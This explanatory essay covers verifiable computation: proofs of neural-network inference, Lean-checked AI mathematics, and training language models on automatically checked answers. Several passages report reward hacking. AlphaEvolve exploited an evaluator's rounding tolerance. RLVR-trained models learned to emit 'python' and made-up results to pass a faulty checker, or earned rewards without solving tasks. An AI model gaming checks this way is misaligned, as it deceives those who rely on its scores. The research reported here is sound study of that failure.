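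Unlike the security of RSA, the soundness of these proofs doesn't depend on an unproven assumption about what is hard to compute. But it is hard to find a prover that can do the work. For a formula with 300 variables, the obvious way to compute an honest prover's messages is to add up about 2^300 terms, which no computer could do.

In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published a protocol for computations that the prover can feasibly carry out. A client with a small computer could use it to delegate work to a large one. The prover and verifier write the computation as layers of additions and multiplications, with each layer using the results of the one before. They start from a claim about the output and use sum-check to turn it into a claim about the previous layer. They repeat this step until they reach a claim about the input, which the verifier has and can check without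 the prover's help.

The prover's work is polynomial in the size of the computation. The verifier's work grows roughly with the length of the input and the number of layers, so the saving is greatest when many operations can run in parallel. The protocol would save little in the Mersenne search, where each of the 136 million squarings depends on the result of the previous one. Pietrzak's protocol avoids this problem using a special property of squaring.

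### Short proofs without a conversation

Like the zero-knowledge proof described earlier, an interactive proof convinces only the person who asks the questions. To convince strangers, a prover can compute the questions from a hash, as GIMPS's software does. But then a cheat can keep trying false proofs in private until the hash produces a question that fails to expose one. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, this takes about 34 attempts on average, so real systems have to make that chance far smaller.

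The proof can also be much shorter than the computation. According to the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, any written proof can be rewritten so that a verifier who reads only a few randomly chosen places will almost always notice if the claim is false. The rewritten proof is long, but in 1992 Joe Kilian showed that the prover doesn't have to send it. The prover sends a short hash that commits them to the whole proof, then reveals only the places the verifier asks about. If another hash chooses the places, the prover and verifier don't need to interact. The result is called a succinct non-interactive argument, rather than a proof, because it is sound only against provers who lack the computing power to break the hash.

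Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *State of the Art Report*, reviewed 128 papers on checking computations this way. They found that verifiers were efficient enough for some real problems, but the resources the prover needed mostly limited the systems to small computations.

### What it costs to prove a neural network's output

Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, which suits these methods. A provider could publish a commitment to the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and attach to each answer a proof that the committed network produced it. Customers could then be sure the provider hadn't substituted a cheaper network. If the proof were zero-knowledge, the provider could keep the weights secret.

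Making such a proof takes much longer than checking it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports figures for zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, on a version of the language model Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. The proof was 183 kilobytes and took 388 seconds to make and 2.36 seconds to check.

*DiFR* (2025) gives zkLLM's proving time for the 13-billion-weight version as 803 seconds per forward pass, which is one run of the network over a text. A language model normally needs a forward pass for every token (a word or part of one) it writes, but the prover doesn't need a separate proof for each token. Once the answer exists, one forward pass over the whole text recomputes the network's prediction at every position. Multiplying 803 seconds by 2,000 tokens, which gives over 18 days, therefore probably greatly overestimates the proving time for an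 answer of that length.

*zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) reports that proving a single forward pass over 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds for models with just over a billion weights. Proving time grew more slowly than model size, from 15.7 seconds for 125 million weights to 130.6 seconds for 13 billion.

A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight per token, or about 13 trillion for 512 tokens and 13 billion weights. A GPU that does 100 trillion operations a second would finish in 0.13 seconds. If the prover ran on similar hardware, the proof took about a thousand times as long as the forward pass. The proofs for PrimeGrid had an overhead of only 0.04% because they use the structure of one calculation.

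In the billion-weight models, softmax, which turns scores into proportions using exponentials, took 56 to 64% of the proving time. Most of the matrix products, which take up most of a model's ordinary running, took only 4.1 to 6.0 seconds to prove. Matrix products are sums of products, so they fit sum-check directly, but exponentials aren't polynomials and need extra techniques.

Proving is slower still on ordinary processors. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports a proving time of 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on a text of only 16 tokens using 32 processor threads. GPT-2 Large took 526 seconds. Longer texts take less time per token, since going from 4 tokens to 32 increased the total proving time only about 1.8 times.

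Spreading the work of proving over many machines shortens the wait for a proof. *NanoZK* (2026) produces a separate proof of about 7 kilobytes for each layer of the network and links the layers by hashes of the values passed between them. With enough machines, the wait is the time for the forward pass plus the time to prove the slowest layer, though the total work is no smaller. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) also splits up large matrices, then merges the separate proofs into one.

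A weaker guarantee takes far less work for the provider. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a lighter protocol in which the provider commits to all the values computed during the run, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals the values along a path through the network. Checking them takes about 12 milliseconds. This check could catch a provider who used a different network, since most values would be wrong, but it would probably miss a single altered value off that path.

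Many of these systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one providers normally run. GPUs usually run neural networks with rounded decimals, but sum-check needs exact arithmetic, so the prover first converts the network to whole-number arithmetic. The proof applies to the converted network, which may occasionally give a different answer from the original.

### Correct execution and correct answers

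Woodcock and colleagues distinguish checking that someone ran a program correctly from checking that the program does what it should. The proofs described here show only that the program was run correctly. If a program for adding up a restaurant bill leaves out the last item, its owner can still produce a valid proof that it was run correctly, even though the total is wrong.

If someone asks a neural network whether a bridge design is safe and it answers yes, a proof can show that the network with the committed weights gave that answer. The proof would be just as valid if the network had guessed or if somebody had trained it to give false answers. It is more useful if independent testers have already examined the network and recorded its commitment, because customers then know their answers come from the network the testers examined. How far to trust the answers still depends on how good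 the tests were.

A customer who can write a program that tests the design could ask for a proof that the program ran and accepted the design. That proof would be better evidence, but it would only be as good as the test.

GIMPS's proofs also show only that a computer did a chain of squarings correctly. They can establish that a number is composite because Fermat's little theorem implies that the number isn't prime if the result isn't 9. No comparable theorem guarantees that a bridge is safe when a neural network classifies it as safe.

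## Mathematics produced by AI and checked by machine

People can often check an AI system's mathematical answer without knowing which network produced it or whether the network ran correctly. How long the check takes depends on the form of the answer. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems produced constructions that a short program can test, formal proofs (written so that a small program can check every step), and prose proofs, which mathematicians have to read.

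### Constructions that a program can score

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for constructions and algorithms, in May 2025. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a second program that scores whatever the first one produces. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It takes programs that scored well from a database and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
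2. A language model proposes changes to one of them.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores the result.
4. The new program goes into the database with its score.

Most of the proposals can be useless, because the evaluator gives them low scores and the search moves on.

One of its results is about how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions the most is 12. One way to fit 12 is to place them in the directions of the points that have 1 or −1 in two coordinates and 0 in the third, such as (1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). Spheres placed this way don't overlap if no two points are closer to each other than the farthest point is to the centre, because their directions are then at least 60 degrees apart. All 12 points are √2 from the centre, and no two are closer together than √2, which takes 66 comparisons to check, one for each pair.

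AlphaEvolve found 593 points in eleven dimensions that pass the same test, one more than the previous record. They form 175,528 pairs, which a computer can check in about a second. The coordinates are whole numbers, so the squared distances are too, and the computer doesn't have to round anything. These checks prove that at least 593 spheres fit, but they don't rule out 594.

Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported in November 2025 that it was very good at exploiting faults in their evaluators. For one problem they wanted a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. To allow for rounding, their evaluator treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, so the evaluator counted unequal distances as equal and gave a high score to a polygon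 that was not a solution. Tao's team recommended exact arithmetic or worst-case bounds on the rounding errors, and said that writing an evaluator without loopholes took considerable effort.

An evaluator also tests only one construction at a time. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs, and anyone can confirm it by expanding the formulas and comparing 4,096 coefficients. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), OpenAI claimed on 24 November 2026 that the best possible exponent for multiplying n × n matrices is exactly 2.25, so that the work grows roughly as n^2.25 and no method can do better for large n. This much broader claim needs a proof, because nobody can try every method on matrices of every size.

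### What Lean's kernel does

OpenAI wrote its main claims about matrices in Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Most of the software helps people, and now AI systems, write proofs, and translates those proofs into a minimal logical language. A small part called the kernel then checks the translated proof step by step.

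Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The text before `:=` is the statement that if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true. The text after it is the proof. In Lean, a proof of "A and B" is a pair made of a proof of A and a proof of B. The name h stands for such a pair, and h.1 and h.2 are its two parts. The kernel works out what the pair after `:=` proves and compares that with the statement. If the parts were in the order h.1, h.2, the kernel would find a proof of A where the statement requires a proof of B and reject the theorem.

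A proof about every whole number is a function that turns any whole number into a proof for that number. The kernel checks the function once, so a finite text can prove infinitely many cases. A formal proof is therefore a certificate for claims that no evaluator could test case by case, and the person checking it doesn't have to understand it or trust its author.

Until recently such certificates took a great deal of work to write. In 1998 Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that nobody can pack spheres more densely than greengrocers stack oranges. Putting the proof into formal language, in systems older than Lean, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had taken 11 days and 13 million lines to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. Dozens of agents proved 30,300 intermediate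 theorems and used 29,500 of them, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

### Whether the statement is the intended one

*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, gives four questions to ask about a Lean proof, especially one by an AI system. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Does it do so without exploiting a fault in Lean?

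Buzzard illustrates the first with a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement, though nobody could prove it.

A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because somebody can prove it. Suppose the author required a, b and c to be positive but also, by mistake, smaller than n. If aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ and a is at least as large as b, then c is at least a + 1, so cⁿ is at least (a + 1)ⁿ, which is at least aⁿ + n × aⁿ⁻¹. Since n is larger than a, this is more than 2aⁿ, and therefore more than aⁿ + bⁿ, which is a contradiction. Lean would accept this short argument as a proof of a theorem labelled Fermat's Last Theorem.

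An expert would spot either mistake in a two-line statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Human experts have reviewed the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main library, but a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 additional lines. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions it needs are in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked some of the most intricate ones.

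He considers the proof itself the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, a real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof should exist. This reasoning wouldn't catch a definition loose enough to cover extra groups, because that would make the theorem easier to prove.

### Faults in Lean

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a short false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean's editor marked as correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces the error to a function that cuts a piece out of a string of text. By the function's mathematical definition, a one-character piece starting at an enormously distant position is empty, but the compiled version returned the whole string. The proof used both results to conclude that an empty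 string equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement follows.

The kernel was not at fault. Lean has an option, native_decide, that lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code instead of having the kernel do the calculation. A proof that uses it carries an extra axiom, an assumption that Lean accepts without proof. A one-line command prints a theorem's axioms, and here it listed a fourth after the three standard ones. The Lean team merged a fix for part of the problem about three hours after the report and fixed the rest within five days.

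Buzzard also mentions a fault in the kernel itself, which de Moura described in August 2026. Printing the axioms may not expose a false proof that depends on such a fault, because the kernel may accept it without an extra axiom. The usual defence is to run the proof through kernels written by other people in other programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that two versions are unlikely to share a bug. This assurance is weaker than the guarantee for forty rounds of Miller–Rabin, because nobody can calculate the chance that two programmers make the same mistake.

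### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest test of these safeguards so far began on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, apart from a well-understood set. The zeros describe how the primes are distributed. Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code.

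A day later, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib declared full confidence in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through Buzzard's four questions. Alpöge had not written the statement he proved, because it was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that put it there. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with formal proofs of their own reliability. Those proofs assume standard set theory, so people still have to take something on trust.

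One checker, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. ixbt.com's *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that on 22 November, after the announcement, Lean's own kernel was still rechecking the complete exported proof, though the communities had listed the kernel among the checkers that had finished. The kernel had already accepted each of the 175,187 files separately, according to a log kept by Andrew Sutherland of MIT and cited in unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

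Sutherland's log also covers an extension of the hypothesis to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Gary Miller showed in 1976 that, if this extension is true, the test that became Miller–Rabin can prove a number prime without random choices. With a later bound by Eric Bach, proving a 130-digit number prime would take about 180,000 values of a.

Before the communities' announcement, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard put the chance that the proof was correct at 98 to 99%. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports his caution that checkers still had to confirm that Alpöge had proved the intended hypothesis. This was the easier part to check, because the hypothesis takes one line to state in Mathlib.

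Few people doubt the result now, but IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports Maynard's view in December that no human yet fully understood the proof. Alpöge has said that Claude often outpaced him. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has circulated a draft explanation of the methods.

By early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for the problem. Its president, Martin Bridson, said, "The rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era." The rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

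### Navier–Stokes and VP ≠ VNP

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to another Clay problem, which asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. The company says that a system of up to 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, and that a model then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spins ever faster as it shrinks, until the equations break down.

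Clay accepts four versions of the problem. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim to have settled the two that amount to a disproof. The result leaves open the other two, which assume no outside force, so it is still unknown whether a fluid left to itself can break down. Someone checking the Lean code therefore has to check which version it states.

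Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the Navier-Stokes problem as solved on the day of the announcement. But IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* noted that the proof had not been independently verified or accepted by the Clay Mathematics Institute. By October, Hales had included the breakdown under a force in his list of formalised theorems. Clay has a two-year wait, so it could not have awarded a prize by December, and OpenAI says it won't claim one.

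Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had worked with Alpöge on related problems, used Lean more cautiously. He published three results with Lean proofs but, according to Computational Complexity (2026), held back a fourth because its check had not finished. Buckmaster also asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on drafts that he and Alpöge had kept in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not seen the work before its release, but it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of Codex had helped improve its models. The Lean proof can't show whether the model was trained on the drafts, just as dividing RSA-260 by Lu's number couldn't show how he had found it.

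The claimed proofs that prompted Aaronson's comment about factoring came from Anthropic and OpenAI on 23 November, about six hours apart. They concern Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture, written VP ≠ VNP. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13 × 13 matrix, each has over six billion terms when written out. A standard shortcut computes the determinant in under a thousand multiplications, but nobody knows a comparable one for the permanent. Valiant conjectured that none exists, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size.

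Both companies published Lean proofs, and three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's, according to Root.cz. Anthropic's documentation, quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, says that "No human mathematician has checked the proof" and that Lean does not establish whether the formal statements match the paper. РБК-Украина's *Прорыв после 47 лет поисков* quotes researchers who praised the work but said that experts needed time to study it. The two proofs take different approaches, so the result is less likely to depend on an unnoticed slip, but the second proof would not help if both formal statements contained the same mistake.

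### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and most results took about three hours of computing at the level of its ChatGPT Pro service.

Buzzard says about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, while Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) says OpenAI had formalised about 42% of the main results. But for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, Buzzard found that the code didn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. If each of the 290 theorems belongs to a different paper, about 252 papers, or 35% of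 the total, have code that at least states the main result.

The rest are proofs in prose. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that a company representative said OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that the company revised 14 more. None of the withdrawn papers had Lean code. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, which is to its credit, but the audit came after publication.

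Independent reviewers had confirmed little. Engadget wrote that the panel of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release had confirmed the results, but IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the panel had not endorsed them. Five weeks later, Buzzard wrote that for many of the papers with Lean code, nobody had yet worked systematically through his four questions, though he had no reason to expect failures.

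One of the October results was OpenAI's claim that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This follows immediately from the Riemann hypothesis, so Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis in November confirmed the claim, but OpenAI's argument could still contain an error.

Sutherland separately questioned how OpenAI produced the papers, which checking the proofs cannot establish. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes his advice to treat claims that a single agent solved problems in one attempt as unverified until others can use the model.

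### From announcement to acceptance

| Result | What people check | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Lu's factor of RSA-260 | One division | A few minutes, mostly copying the numbers |
| 593 spheres in eleven dimensions | 175,528 distances | About a second of computing |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines of Lean | 28 minutes for one checker; a day until the communities' announcement |
| Kepler conjecture | A long paper and its computer calculations | Four years, after which referees were "99%" sure |

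The twelve referees of the Kepler proof never became certain it was correct, so Hales began a formal version in 2003. He finished it in 2014, sixteen years after announcing the original proof. OpenAI's prose manuscripts are now starting the same kind of review by mathematicians. Hundreds of claimed results arrived on one day, and a major result typically takes months or years to review.

The Riemann proof took a day to check, which is not typical for Lean either. Alpöge supplied the formal proof with his announcement, experts had vetted the statement beforehand, and dozens of people lent their time and computers. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after the company lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. Somebody still has to read the definitions in Axiom's classification of finite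 simple groups, and more computers would not help with that.

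## Training language models on answers that can be checked

AI companies also use automatic checks to train their models. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model answers questions, a program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones that passed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the name to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and credits DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with making the method popular. The earlier standard method scored answers with a second model trained on people's preferences. A checking program is cheap to run and needs no human raters, and many researchers assumed that a model could not easily earn its rewards without solving the problem.

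### One round of training

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides a round of training into four steps. Suppose the question is "What are the two prime factors of 3233?"

1. The model writes several answers, say eight. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
2. A program checks each answer. The reward is 1 if the answer is two numbers greater than 1 whose product is 3233, and 0 otherwise. Suppose two answers are 53 × 61 and the other six are wrong.
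3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group to get the answer's advantage.
4. Training adjusts the model's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one become less likely.

The advantage of an answer with reward r is

A = (r − m) / s,

where m is the mean reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. Here m is 0.25 and s is about 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one of the eight had been right, its advantage would have been 2.65, so a rare success gets a bigger push.

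If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This would happen if the question asked for the factors of RSA-2048, even though checking each answer would take a fraction of a second. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion more generally with a mathematical model of training, in which training can make a rare right answer common, but not one that the model never produces.

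If the check allowed 1 as a factor, the answer 1 × 3233 would earn the full reward. The same trick works for every number, so a model would learn it far more easily than factoring.

The check covers only the model's final answer. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so if a response with the right answer contains a mistaken step, training makes that step more likely too.

### Wei's verifier's law

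The AI researcher Jason Wei made a general claim about such training in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). His "verifier's law" is that the easier it is to verify answers to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He expects AI to solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He lists five conditions, and factoring a 2,048-bit number meets four of them:

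| Wei's condition | Factoring a 2,048-bit number |
|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good answer is | Yes |
| Checking an answer takes a few seconds at most | Yes, it takes one multiplication |
| Many answers can go through the check at once | Yes |
| The check closely tracks the quality of the answer | Yes, it passes no wrong factors |
| It is easy to rank different answers to the same problem | No, dividing by a wrong number doesn't show how close it was |

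Wei notes that most AI benchmarks fail the fifth condition too, and that averaging over many questions makes up for it. Averaging would work for six-digit numbers, because a model could go from factoring 10% of them to 20% and then 30%. It wouldn't help with 2,048-bit numbers, because the score would stay at zero.

The law covers only tasks that are possible to solve, so a failure to factor RSA-2048 would not refute it. This makes the law hard to test, because often the only good evidence that a checkable problem is solvable is that someone has solved it.

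The task would meet all five conditions if a trainer asked for a program that factors 100-digit numbers, rather than the factors of one huge number, and rewarded faster programs. Even a 1% improvement in speed would then earn a higher reward. AlphaEvolve, Wei's main example, searches for better programs in this way, and Lu's agents had a similar task when they optimised his GPU code.

Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing work in advance, such as writing an answer key or tests. For other tasks, checking takes longer than answering. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

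One of his examples is less convincing. He says any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working properly. A layperson can see that the photos load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely. If a trainer rewarded a model for building websites that look right to a layperson, unsafe ones would pass.

### How a small error rate swamps the right answers

Suppose one candidate answer in 1,000 is right, and a check accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, it accepts the right one and about ten wrong ones. Only about 9% of the accepted answers are right, even though the check is correct 99% of the time.

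The result depends heavily on how rare right answers are:

| Share of candidates that are right | Share of wrong answers passed | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | None | 100% |

The last row describes a factoring check. Someone could give it random guesses for years and still trust the first one it accepted. Any other check has to become more accurate as the problems get harder, because fewer of the candidates are right. When one candidate in 1,000 is right, the check can accept only about one in every 9,000 wrong answers if 90% of the answers it accepts are to be right.

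Freivalds's check of a matrix product can reach that level through repetition, because each run uses fresh random numbers. Rerunning a fixed set of software tests normally doesn't help, because the result is the same each time.

Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two checkers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A program that compared final answers with a key passed no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of the right ones. Programs like this can reject an answer of 0.5 when the key has 1/2. A language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. If one candidate answer in 1,000 were right, only about one in 400 of the answers the judge accepted would be right.

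### What training does with the errors

In the example with a 1% error rate, about ten of every eleven rewards go to wrong answers. Whether training then makes wrong answers more common depends on whether the same wrong answers pass the check every time.

If the errors are random, each wrong answer has only a 1% chance of a reward, while each right answer is certain of one. Right answers therefore do better on average and become more common. Rad and colleagues express this with a quantity J, the share of right answers the check passes minus the share of wrong ones, here 0.99. If p is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, their equation for its rate of change is

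dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η sets the speed of training and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, p falls towards zero, and a lower J mostly just slows this down. When J is negative, p rises. The researchers tested this by training a small model to write Python programs and adding errors to its rewards. Its accuracy improved when J was positive and got worse when J was negative.

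Other experiments fit the theory less neatly. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% when they left the rewards alone. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%. J was still 0.4, so by the theory the model should only have learned more slowly.

Trainers can partly correct for random errors if they know the error rates. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) subtract the rate of false acceptances from each reward and divide the result by J. For the language-model judge above, J is 0.838 − 0.336 = 0.502, so an accepted answer gets 1.32 and a rejected one gets −0.67. Right answers then average 1 and wrong ones average 0, as they would with a perfect check. The correction works only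 on average and can't identify which accepted answers are wrong.

Systematic errors are more dangerous. Suppose the same 1% of wrong answers always pass because they share a feature that the check overlooks. These answers receive the same reward as right answers and are ten times as common. If training increased all accepted answers in proportion, the model would eventually pass the check almost every time but be right only about 9% of the time. It could do even worse, because in Rad and colleagues' analysis, when several kinds of answer receive the same reward, the kind that was most common at the start eventually crowds out the rest.

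Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how a checker's systematic errors affect a model trained on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a perfect checker and added one fault at a time. Some faults made the checker reject right answers in a certain format. The model learned to avoid that format and eventually did about as well as with the perfect checker.

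Faults that let wrong answers pass did more damage. One version of the checker accepted any answer close to the right number. By about step 50 it was passing nearly every wrong answer the model gave, so rewards hardly differed between answers, the model had little left to learn from, and accuracy levelled off.

Two other versions accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that OLMo3-7B, one of the models in the experiment, reached a final accuracy of 85.6% with the perfect checker. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly correct working and reached 64.3%. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write code-like text followed by a made-up result, instead of the working that used to give right answers.

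The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. A fault in the checker that almost never matters in a test of existing answers can ruin a model if training leads the model to it. Gupta and Joshi describe the same pattern with ordinary tests and language-model judges, where models learned to earn rewards without doing the task.

This doesn't always happen. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports training three model families with ordinary but weak sets of software tests. The share of wrong programs that passed didn't grow in any of them, and in one it seemed to shrink. The tests were too lenient but still separated right from wrong on average, so J was positive. Even so, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a predictable group of tasks. The study suggests that not every loophole leads to collapse, although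 longer training might have found one that did.

### OpenAI's audits of coding tests

Software tests are the usual check for code, both in training and in benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, has 500 tasks from open-source projects. A model changes a project's code to fix a problem, and a program runs tests on the result. For about eighteen months, AI companies commonly reported their models' scores on the benchmark.

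OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) recommended that people stop using the benchmark. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate is probably lower among the other 362 tasks, since faulty tests make models more likely to fail.

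The audit also found that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original human fixes, presumably because the models had seen them in training. If a test requires some incidental detail of the original fix, a model that has memorised the fix will pass, while one that writes a different correct solution may fail.

The tests also accept incorrect solutions. Gupta and Joshi report that a program searching for weaknesses found known-incorrect solutions that passed the tests on 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it tried. Writing more tests doesn't necessarily help. When researchers had a language model write additional tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct solution.

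OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, its second such audit in one year. It used software to search the models' attempts and failure records for likely faults in the tasks. The score measures only how many solutions passed the tests, so someone has to examine the tests to know how many solutions were correct.

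False rejections also make training less effective. In an audit of 226,000 answers that a rule-based maths checker had rejected, 38.5% were right. Gupta and Joshi report that fixing these errors raised a model's accuracy after training from 51.8% to 54.5%. This modest gain is consistent with the evidence that false rejections do less harm than false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger.

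### Whether language models check better than they solve

For many tasks, nobody can write a good test, so trainers ask a language model to judge the answers. This helps only if the model recognises right answers more reliably than it produces them. It may not, though people often assume it does because so many problems are easier to check than to solve. That comparison is between the best method for checking and the best method for solving, and a language model may not use either.

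In 2024 Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam and Subbarao Kambhampati tested GPT-4 on arithmetic puzzles, graph colouring and planning, all tasks where a simple program can check an answer. GPT-4's results often got worse when it criticised its own answers and tried again, but improved considerably when a correct program did the checking. GPT-4 is now an old model, so this is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that a model can fail at checks that are trivial for a program.

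*Hard2Verify* (2025) gives a more favourable result on very difficult mathematics. Human experts marked each step of solutions by three models, and each model then marked its own steps. All three agreed with the experts on a larger share of steps than they had written correctly. *Hard2Verify* takes this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving.

The comparison sets a low bar, however. Suppose the experts accept 70% of a model's steps. If the model marks every step as correct, it agrees with the experts 70% of the time, which is the same as its score for solving. A higher score means that the model can spot some of its own mistakes, but it may still miss most of them.

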